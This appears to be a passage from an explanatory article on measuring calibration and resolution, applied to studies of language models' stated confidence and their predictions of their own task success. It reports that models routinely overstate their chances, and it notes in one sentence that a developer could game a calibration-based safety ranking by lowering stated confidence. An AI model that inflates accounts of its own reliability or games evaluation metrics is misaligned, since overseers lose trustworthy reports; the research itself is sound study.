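This is zero only if q equals p. Otherwise the histogram has a step at p. Forecasts with other stated probabilities have their steps elsewhere, so they cannot cancel this step. A flat histogram therefore means that q equals p for every probability the forecaster uses, which is auto-calibration.

Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% can't produce a step in the histogram, but when they are wrong, their PIT values pile up at its ends. The random-certainty forecaster states 100% for about 160 tasks that fail, which get PIT values of 1, and 0% for about 160 that succeed, which get PIT values of 0. These are 32% of all the values, so the error is easy to see.

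The guarantee no longer holds if there is a third outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan give a counterexample in numbers, which could describe tasks that end in failure, partial success or full success:

| | Forecast (failure, partial, full) | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| The other half | 50%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 37.5%, 37.5% |

Both forecasts are wrong, but the histogram is flat because the extra failures in the first half make up for the missing failures in the second. If an evaluator counts partial and full success as one outcome, the forecast for every task becomes a 50% chance of failure. This yes-or-no forecast leaves out the details that the forecaster got wrong, and it is auto-calibrated because half of the tasks do fail.

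Resin and colleagues compare many more kinds of calibration and find that eight of them are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes, including auto-calibration, probabilistic calibration and class-wise calibration. A few remain weaker, including confidence calibration, which machine-learning researchers often use and which checks only the probability of the answer the forecaster favours. Suppose a forecaster gives the model an 80% chance of completing each task in one half of a set and a 20% chance for each task in the other half, and the model completes 90% of the first half and 30% of the second. The favoured answer is right 90% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second, or 80% overall, which matches the forecaster's confidence. Yet the true success rate is 10 points higher than stated in both halves.

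Modal calibration is also weaker, because it requires only that the favoured answer be the more likely one. The biased forecaster meets this requirement by favouring success on the easy tasks and failure on the hard ones, even though both probabilities are wrong.

Marginal calibration also remains strictly weaker. The random-certainty forecaster meets it because its forecasts average 20%, but the model completes only 20% of the tasks that this forecaster calls certain successes.

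### Why a stricter test doesn't expose the base-rate forecast

The base-rate forecaster always states a probability of 20%, and the model completes 20% of the tasks, which is all that auto-calibration requires. This forecaster therefore passes all eight equivalent tests and the weaker ones.

Resin and colleagues describe auto-calibration as the strongest kind of calibration that depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, so a stricter test needs more information about the questions. If each task were labeled easy or hard, an evaluator could check calibration separately for each label. The base-rate forecast would be 60 points too low for the easy tasks and 15 points too high for the hard ones. Such checks, which researchers study under the name multicalibration, can only find differences that show up in the labels the evaluator has.

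*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) makes the same point about language models' confidence in their answers. A model that answers half of its questions correctly gets an ECE of zero if it always states 50% confidence, the same score it would get by stating 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of models' confidence before and after reasoning, reports the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE.

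In a real test, the base-rate forecaster may even have a lower ECE than the ideal one. Suppose the model happens to complete 165 easy tasks instead of the expected 160, and 36 hard ones instead of 40. The ideal forecaster's ECE counts both differences, which total 9 tasks in 1,000, or 0.009. The base-rate forecaster has only one group, so the differences mostly cancel and its ECE is 0.001. Its ECE can never be higher than the ideal forecaster's in this example, because differences in opposite directions cancel in its ECE but are added together in the ideal forecaster's. Averaged over many tests, the base-rate forecaster's ECE would be about 0.007 and the ideal forecaster's about 0.009. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on ECE and the other calibration measures known at the time, always stating the average of the true probabilities gives an expected error at least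 as low as stating the true probabilities themselves.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes the base-rate forecaster from the ideal one. Murphy's decomposition, which Pohle extended to other kinds of forecast, shows where the difference comes from. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation that compares the original forecasts, recalibrated forecasts and the base-rate forecast.

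Sort the questions into groups by their stated probability. Group k contains a share w_k of the questions, its stated probability is p_k, and the event occurs in a share f_k of its cases. If a forecaster stated some number c for every question in this group, the average squared error would be

f_k(1 − c)² + (1 − f_k)c² = (c − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k).

The second term is the same whatever the forecaster states. Each set of forecasts uses a different value of c, and averaging over the groups gives its Brier score. Here b is the base rate:

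- **Original forecasts** (c = p_k): Σ w_k(p_k − f_k)² + Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k)
- **Recalibrated forecasts** (c = f_k): Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k)
- **Base-rate forecast** (c = b): Σ w_k(f_k − b)² + Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k)

The base-rate forecast's score also equals b(1 − b), because all the questions form a single group in which the event occurs in a share b of cases. The three parts of the decomposition come from subtracting these scores:

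- Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, Σ w_k(p_k − f_k)².
- Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, Σ w_k(f_k − b)².
- Uncertainty is the base-rate score, b(1 − b).

Putting them together gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the miscalibration term in Pohle's version, so a higher value is worse. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) also calls resolution "discrimination", which is a different measure from the AUROC.

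The biased forecaster's original Brier score is 0.0925. Recalibration would change its 95% forecasts to 80% and its 20% forecasts to 5%, which lowers the score to 0.07. The base-rate forecast scores 0.16. Reliability is therefore 0.0925 − 0.07 = 0.0225, and resolution is 0.16 − 0.07 = 0.09. The table gives the long-run values for all four forecasters.

| | Base rate | Ideal | Random certainty | Biased |
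|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 20% for all 1,000 | 80% for 200, 5% for 800 | 100% for 200, 0% for 800 | 95% for 200, 20% for 800 |
| Observed frequencies | 20% | 80%, 5% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 5% |
| Average stated probability | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Average distance to 0 or 1 (lower is sharper) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0225 |
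| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.070 | 0.320 | 0.0925 |

An evaluator who used only ECE would wrongly prefer the base-rate forecaster to the biased one. The biased forecaster separates the easy tasks from the hard ones perfectly, and subtracting 15 points from each of its forecasts would make it ideal. A forecaster can have a calibration error of zero even when its forecasts contain no information about individual questions.

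The decomposition also shows that an imperfect forecaster is better than the base rate when its resolution is larger than its reliability term, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out. The biased forecaster meets this condition, with a resolution of 0.09 and a reliability term of 0.0225. Its skill score is 42%, compared with 56% for the ideal forecaster. The earlier timid model, which stated 45% and 55%, fails because its reliability term of 0.14 is larger than its resolution.

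Siegert's subtraction works for other scores too. On the logarithmic score, the biased forecaster gets 0.36, its recalibrated version 0.26 and the base-rate forecaster 0.50. The biased forecaster's reliability is therefore about 0.10 and its resolution about 0.24. The random-certainty forecaster's reliability term is infinite, because it gives zero probability to some events that happen.

### What should evaluators reward?

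Gneiting and colleagues recommended maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, but the result depends on which kind of calibration evaluators require. If they require only marginal calibration, the random-certainty forecaster ranks first. It meets the requirement because its average forecast equals the base rate, and no forecaster can be sharper than one that states only 0% and 100%.

A forecaster with perfect foresight would do no better under this rule. It would state 100% for the 200 tasks the model will complete and 0% for the other 800. The random-certainty forecaster states the same numbers in the same proportions, so the two have identical sharpness and marginal calibration, even though the perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0 and the random-certainty forecaster has 0.32. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to check each forecast against its outcome.

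Auto-calibration includes that check. If a forecaster is auto-calibrated, the stated probability in each group equals the observed frequency, so reliability is zero and resolution equals the variance of the stated probabilities. The decomposition becomes

Brier score = b(1 − b) − variance of the stated probabilities.

This is the sharpness principle for yes-or-no questions. In the example, only the base-rate and ideal forecasters are auto-calibrated. Their forecasts have variances of 0 and 0.09 respectively, so the ideal forecaster is sharper and the principle correctly ranks it first.

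The principle doesn't cover the biased forecaster, because that forecaster isn't auto-calibrated. For such forecasters, evaluators should reward resolution and penalize miscalibration together, as the Brier score does. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives an extreme case of what can go wrong if they reward resolution alone. A forecaster who states 0% whenever the event occurs and 100% whenever it doesn't has the highest possible resolution, which would be 0.16 in the example, but it has a reliability term of 1 and a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

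An older meteorological definition of sharpness depends on the outcomes. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) describes how Frederick Sanders divided the Brier score into reliability and a term he called sharpness, Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k), which is the score that remains after recalibration. Resolution is uncertainty minus this term, so by this definition the random-certainty forecaster is no sharper than the base-rate forecaster.

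### Measuring resolution with real data

The example is easy to analyse because each forecaster uses at most two probabilities. Real models may use many, with only a few cases for each, which can make resolution look much higher than it is. Suppose a forecaster states a different random number for each of the 1,000 tasks. Each group then contains one task, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. If the model completes 200 tasks, the formula gives a resolution of 0.16, the same as for perfect foresight, even though the forecasts contain no information.

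Evaluators can avoid this by grouping similar probabilities into bins, but using too many bins makes each observed frequency depend heavily on chance, and using too few hides real differences between forecasts. Sun and colleagues studied recalibration with bins that each hold the same number of cases. They found that the best number of bins grows roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so an evaluator with eight times as many questions should use only about twice as many bins.

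Binning also means that the three parts usually no longer add up to the Brier score of the original forecasts. They add up to the score of a forecaster who states each bin's average probability. This can hide errors, as in the earlier example of a single bin in which the tasks given 12% and 18% had each other's success rates. The usual formula gives that bin a reliability term of zero. Siegert's method takes the original forecasts' score, 0.1302, and subtracts the score that the bin's observed frequency of 15% would get, 0.1275, which gives a reliability term of 0.0027. The method still can't show that the forecaster separates the two groups, because a single bin always has zero resolution.

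The resolution term also depends on which reference forecast evaluators choose. Siegert argues that the long-run average is often a poor reference because a better one is easily available. Siegert's example uses forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, made one to three months ahead. Summers were getting warmer, so a simple forecast based on the previous summer did better than the long-run average. Using the previous-summer forecast as the reference reduced the measured resolution on the CRPS from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees.

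Similarly, an evaluator who already knows which of the 1,000 tasks are easy learns nothing from the ideal forecaster. The reference would be 80% for the easy tasks and 5% for the hard ones, so the forecaster's resolution relative to it would be zero.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates two confidence estimators that both have perfect ECE. One gives every answer the same probability, based on the average difficulty of all the questions. Its Brier score is 0.25 and its AUROC is no better than chance. The other uses the difficulty of each question but ignores the answer. Its Brier score is 0.17, its AUROC is 0.83, and its resolution compared with the base rate is about 0.08, so it looks informative. But it gives a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question the same probability, so it would not help someone choose between them.

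## Do language models' confidence statements carry more than the base rate?

A model's stated confidence can be too high on every question, which recalibration can fix. It can also be nearly the same for right and wrong answers, and recalibration then turns it into little more than a base-rate forecast. Researchers have found both faults on questions with known answers. The two faults are easy to confuse because some studies score the raw statements and others score recalibrated ones.

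### Three confidence signals from small models

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of estimating whether a model's answer is right. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on six sets of factual and mathematical questions, and committed to their hypotheses and pass rules in advance. The three signals were:

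- **Stated confidence:** the model chooses one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea".
- **Internal probe:** a small classifier reads the model's internal activations before it answers. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether the model would give inconsistent answers if asked repeatedly.
- **Sample agreement:** the model answers the question ten times, and the signal is how far the answers agree.

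All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of them correctly. The table adds the base-rate forecast and each signal's skill relative to it.

| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 15% |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 25% |
| Sample agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 28% |
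| Base-rate forecast | 0 | 0 | 0.202 | 0% |

An evaluator who chose by ECE would pick stated confidence, the least informative of the three signals. Sample agreement has the worst ECE but twice the resolution, which outweighs its poorer calibration. It also costs about ten times as much to run. The ECE figures also depend on the number of bins. They use 15, and with 10 the probe's ECE falls to 0.034, almost level with the 0.033 for stated confidence.

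Ghosh and colleagues compare stated confidence to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set behind the table, the recalibrated signal never rises above 50%. But when they asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of the 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, far from the base rate.

To produce the signal in the table, Ghosh and colleagues converted the five labels to probabilities with a fixed mapping, then recalibrated these probabilities separately for each combination of model and question set. They don't name the function they used. The low ECE therefore comes mostly from the recalibration. The statements ended up near the base rate because the labels contained little information about which answers were right.

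Correcting the raw overconfidence would improve the Brier score much more than adding information beyond the base rate. A forecaster who stated 90% for each of the 842 questions would score about 0.58. Stating the base rate instead would lower the score to 0.20, and using sample agreement would lower it only a little further, to 0.15.

Even the resolution of 0.032 may come mostly from recalibration, which adjusts for how often each model is right on each question set, rather than from the models' statements. Suppose a model gets 10% of one set right and 50% of another set of the same size, and its confidence statements contain no information. Recalibration would change every statement to about 10% in the first set and 50% in the second, giving the pooled forecasts a resolution of 0.04. Ghosh and colleagues saw signs of this effect. Across all questions, the correlation between stated confidence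 and the internal probe rose from 0.09 before recalibration to 0.83 after it, mostly because both signals now reflected the difficulty of the sets. Sample agreement was recalibrated in the same way on the same questions, so its extra resolution probably comes from distinguishing individual questions.

These models are small, at 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and come from a single family. The 842 questions cover only 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. Larger models' stated confidence may be more informative about their errors.

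### Larger models against the base rate

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions need spatial reasoning, a quarter need precise calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word from a well-known text. The rest ask for facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose one of four options and stated the probability that its choice was right.

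They compared the models with someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. But a random guesser is right only a quarter of the time, so this comparison doesn't show whether a model that is usually right states lower confidence on the answers it gets wrong. A better comparison is a forecaster who gives the model's answers and always states the model's overall accuracy. That forecaster's Brier score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and the table uses it to calculate skill for some of the models. The table also includes a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

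| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| GPT-5 High | 76% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0% |
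| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |

By this measure, 12 of the 15 models beat the base rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro matches it, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite do worse. The ranking also changes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Gemini achieves it partly by answering more questions correctly. Claude's stated probabilities give an evaluator more information beyond its accuracy than Gemini's do.

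The mix of questions makes this test easier than it looks. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial questions right but only 28% of the unknowable ones, so identifying the unknowable questions is enough to separate many right answers from wrong ones. The models did identify them, and usually stated about 25% confidence. Skill scores might be much lower on a set where every question looked equally answerable. Refusals also affect the results for some models. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each of these as a random choice with 25% confidence. Some of that model's measured skill may therefore come from the scoring rule.

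### Calibration on very hard questions

Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is one of the few places that publish a calibration figure for many models. The figure is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bins. As of the leaderboard's last update in autumn 2026, the most accurate model gets 55% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 39 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets 46% right with an error of 51 points, GPT-5.4 Pro 44% with an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 36% with an error of 47. Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries, gets 46% right, but its calibration error isn't listed.

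Two of these errors are close to what the models would get by always stating 100% confidence. Each model's error would then equal its share of wrong answers, which is 45 points for the most accurate model and 54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The errors of GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are further below the 56 and 64 points that total certainty would give them. Another model near the top does better still, with an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20. When *Humanity's Last Exam* first came out, typical models had accuracies below 10% and errors above 80. By August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam had an accuracy of 25% and an error of 50. A model that always claimed certainty would also have reduced its error over this period, just by getting more questions right.

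A low error on this exam is weak evidence that a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, examined why OpenAI's o3 had an error of only 34 points when its predecessor o1 had 83. They replaced each of o3's stated confidences with a random number from 0 to 100 and got an error of 36, not significantly different from the real one. o3's stated confidences were spread almost evenly over the whole range and averaged 55%, whereas o1's averaged 93%. Because both models were wrong most of the time, stating lower confidence was enough to reduce the error. Within the exam, Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy. However, o3's confidence averaged 84% on a set of easy school mathematics problems, so it did at least distinguish an easy set from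 a hard one.

The Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale AI, uses this measure to rank models for safety. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, the center's Risk Index averages six tests, one of which is miscalibration on the exam. A developer could improve a model's result on this test by making it state lower confidence on all hard questions.

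Developers' reports on recent models describe the problem in words. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, the company says the model abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions without reference material, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Neither finding can be turned into a Brier score, because neither includes a stated probability for each answer.

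### How the request changes the number

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had a model judge whether a proposed answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to the word "true" as its confidence. Lin and colleagues trained a model the same year to state its confidence in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assign to the answer text. But Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that those probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer, so the result of such a comparison can depend on how the researcher measures them.

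Models' stated confidence depends heavily on how they are asked for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models about each answer in three ways: with a number from 0 to 100, with the five labels, and with a choice between answering and passing. If the three formats measured the same thing, a question that ranked high on one should rank high on the others. They had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

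The models' choices between answering and passing also show that they did not act on their stated confidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that really had 90% confidence should therefore always answer, but the models passed 26.8% of the time when they stated 90 or higher.

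Small changes in wording can affect larger models' stated confidence too. Han and colleagues added a request for the model to explain its confidence score. On the school mathematics problems, this cut o3's calibration error from 24 points to 9, because the model stopped stating confidences below 50%. Its accuracy stayed at 97%, and it never gave the requested explanation. The other three models' calibration errors didn't change.

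A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On multiple-choice questions, the models' confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. With verbal labels instead of percentages, the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

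They also asked about all four options of each question, so the stated probabilities should have added up to 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how they measured confidence. When each option was presented as the user's suggestion, the range was 135% to 243%. One option in four is correct, so a forecaster who always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. The six chat models scored worse, between 0.25 and 0.70, when asked for percentages about answers presented as their own. This test is unusually hard because the model must assess three wrong answers that it may never have given. But the bias also appeared on questions without listed options, where it averaged 8 to 17 points when models were asked for percentages.

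Most of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after this training, using the probabilities assigned to the answer options. The training raised accuracy by about 4 points on average but ECE by 13, and the chat format added almost 3 more points of ECE. For Llama 3.1 8B, the training and chat format together raised ECE from 0.07 to 0.17. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is an easy way to undo some of this overconfidence, but it doesn't necessarily help separate right answers from wrong ones.

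When a model states its confidence can affect discrimination as well as calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after the model answers. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC was 0.50 before answering, no better than guessing, and 0.79 after. The improvement was modest for factual recall, perhaps because working through a calculation gives a model more evidence about whether its answer is right than naming a fact does.

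### Overconfidence or missing information?

If stated confidence has little value even after recalibration, the model either lacks the relevant information or has it but doesn't include it in its statement. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for such unstated information by training probes to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer would turn out to be right. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events, using questions whose outcomes were already known and prompts that included relevant news articles.

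On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. The model was nearly calibrated when it stated less than 50% confidence but overconfident above that. It was right 70% of the time when it stated 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. Accuracy still rose with stated confidence, so recalibration could correct most of the calibration error without new information.

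The ECE comparison favours the probe because Sarfati and colleagues fitted it to thousands of known outcomes but did not recalibrate the stated confidence. When they did recalibrate stated confidence, in a mathematics test with a model trained to state calibrated probabilities, its ECE was slightly better than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143).

Two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, did worse on both measures. Their stated confidence had ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255 and AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69, while the probes had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78. Some of the probes' advantage could have come from reasoning text that already contained the answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the advantage in AUROC remained for GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer statistically clear for GLM-4.7-Flash. At least one of these models therefore had information about its errors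 that its stated confidence did not reflect.

Discrimination can also disappear when the questions change. The AUROC of the forecasting model's stated confidence fell to 0.587 on news questions from Al Jazeera, a source it had not trained on. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. On one test set, where models got only about 20% right, every method the study tried for eliciting or training stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51. Recalibration on such a set would produce only a base-rate forecast.

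Overconfidence is usually the larger fault in raw confidence statements. It accounts for most of the error in the small Qwen models and in the early results on Humanity's Last Exam, and it can hide useful information. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a skill of zero on Confidence Bench, but its ECE of 0.198 implies a reliability term of at least 0.198², or 0.039, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower its Brier score from 0.213 to about 0.174 or less, for a skill of at least 18%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 200 questions, but it suggests that the model's statements contain information that its overconfidence cancels out in the score.

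Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence was poorly calibrated and carried little information beyond the base rate. Nearly all its stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%, but its accuracy was almost the same whatever it stated. Recalibration would remove most of its very large calibration error, but the result would be close to a base-rate forecast, with a Brier score of about 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, but its stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well.

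## How well do models predict their own capabilities and safety behaviour?

Evaluators also want to know whether a model could complete a task or would refuse a request. On software tasks, models usually predict far more successes than they achieve, and their predictions separate the tasks they can do from those they can't only moderately well. They predict their own refusals much better. Researchers have hardly tested models' predictions about dangerous tasks.

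### Coding tasks predicted in advance

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments with Llama, GPT and Claude models. In the first, the models predicted their success on 1,140 Python tasks. The prompt included a warning that it would be a very serious mistake to fail a task they had predicted they would solve.

Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, so none was calibrated even on average. Most models still discriminated between successes and failures better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

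The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model was offered nine coding contracts in a row. It could accept or decline each one, and could see the results of those it had already accepted. An accepted contract earned the model $1 if its code was correct and lost it $1 if not. Across 512 sequences, Barkan and colleagues drew half the tasks from those all the models had solved and half from those all had failed. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered.

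All the models remained overconfident, and most improved their AUROC only slightly. But the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered.

For example, suppose a model accepts 95% of the contracts it can fulfil and 81% of those it can't. It earns about 7 cents per contract offered. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 65% of the contracts it can fulfil and 35% of those it can't, it earns 15 cents. Both patterns can occur at the same AUROC of about 0.71, so the model can double its profit without getting any better at telling which contracts it can fulfil.

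Each model mostly acted on its stated probabilities, accepting contracts above some threshold and declining those below it. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested did not act on their stated confidence in this way. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in the same reply.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 multi-step software problems and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after their first step. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete. It then fell below its starting level as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did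 no better than the others.

### Lower confidence or better information?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one copy of a model attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to existing software. Other copies, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before the work, during it or after seeing the finished patch. In one version of the final review, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

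The table shows the estimates made after the work, along with the Brier score of the base-rate forecast.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average stated probability, standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ECE, standard review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, standard review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
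| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, standard review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, bug-finding review | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score, base-rate forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and none beat the base-rate forecast with either review. Discrimination was close to chance in the standard review, though 100 tasks are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

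The bug-finding prompt improved ECE for every model. It could have done this by lowering all the estimates by about the same amount, which helps any overconfident forecaster, or by lowering them more for patches that fail, which adds information. To find out which, Kaddour and colleagues compared the average drop for patches that worked with the average drop for patches that failed.

For GPT-5.2 Codex, the drops were 11 and 12 points, so the prompt had only shifted all the estimates down. Its AUROC didn't improve. Kaddour and colleagues then recalibrated the estimates from the standard review with Platt scaling, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes. This reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the bug-finding prompt reduced it to 0.30.

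An ECE of 0.01 is better than even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually get on 100 new tasks. A forecaster who always stated the true success rate of 35% would miss the observed rate by about 4 points on average, by chance. The recalibrated ECE may therefore understate the error on new tasks. Recalibration also can't improve the ranking of the patches, so with an AUROC of 0.58 the recalibrated estimates would still be a poor guide to which ones work.

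For the other two models, the prompt may have added information. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for patches that worked and 18 for those that failed, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Both models' AUROCs rose, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for either model.

An average estimate can mislead because overconfidence can shrink even as the estimates get worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones. When Claude judged attempts that were a quarter, half and three-quarters complete, its average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%. By the halfway point, its overconfidence had shrunk from 31 points to 10, but its AUROC had fallen from 0.62 to 0.52. As the work went on, its estimates fell more for attempts that succeeded (46 points on average) than for those that failed (38 points).

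More information didn't clearly improve the predictions either. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than in the standard review afterwards, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the model's confidence. On one task, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after the model saw a patch that turned out to be wrong.

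### Newer and more capable models

More recent studies mostly find the same overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on another. The two smaller models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

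Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores allow a comparison with the base rate. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the first benchmark, where it succeeded 72.8% of the time. Always stating 72.8% would have scored 0.20 or better, so GLM-5.2, the best forecaster of the three, did slightly worse than if it had stated its base rate every time.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open mathematics problems in geometric analysis. The model listed 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling and stated a probability for each. Khaitan and colleagues removed those that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 of the 87 (10.3%).

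The model was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.513, but it ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 3 of the 8 problems to which it gave an 80% to 89% chance of success, and only 2 of the 42 to which it gave 50% to 59%. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the base-rate forecast's 0.09. Replacing each probability with the success rate in its band would lower the score to about 0.08, only slightly better than the base-rate forecast, and some of that difference could be luck because the model solved so few problems. The model also chose the problems itself and left out any that it thought it would probably fail, so its AUROC on a broader set could be quite different.

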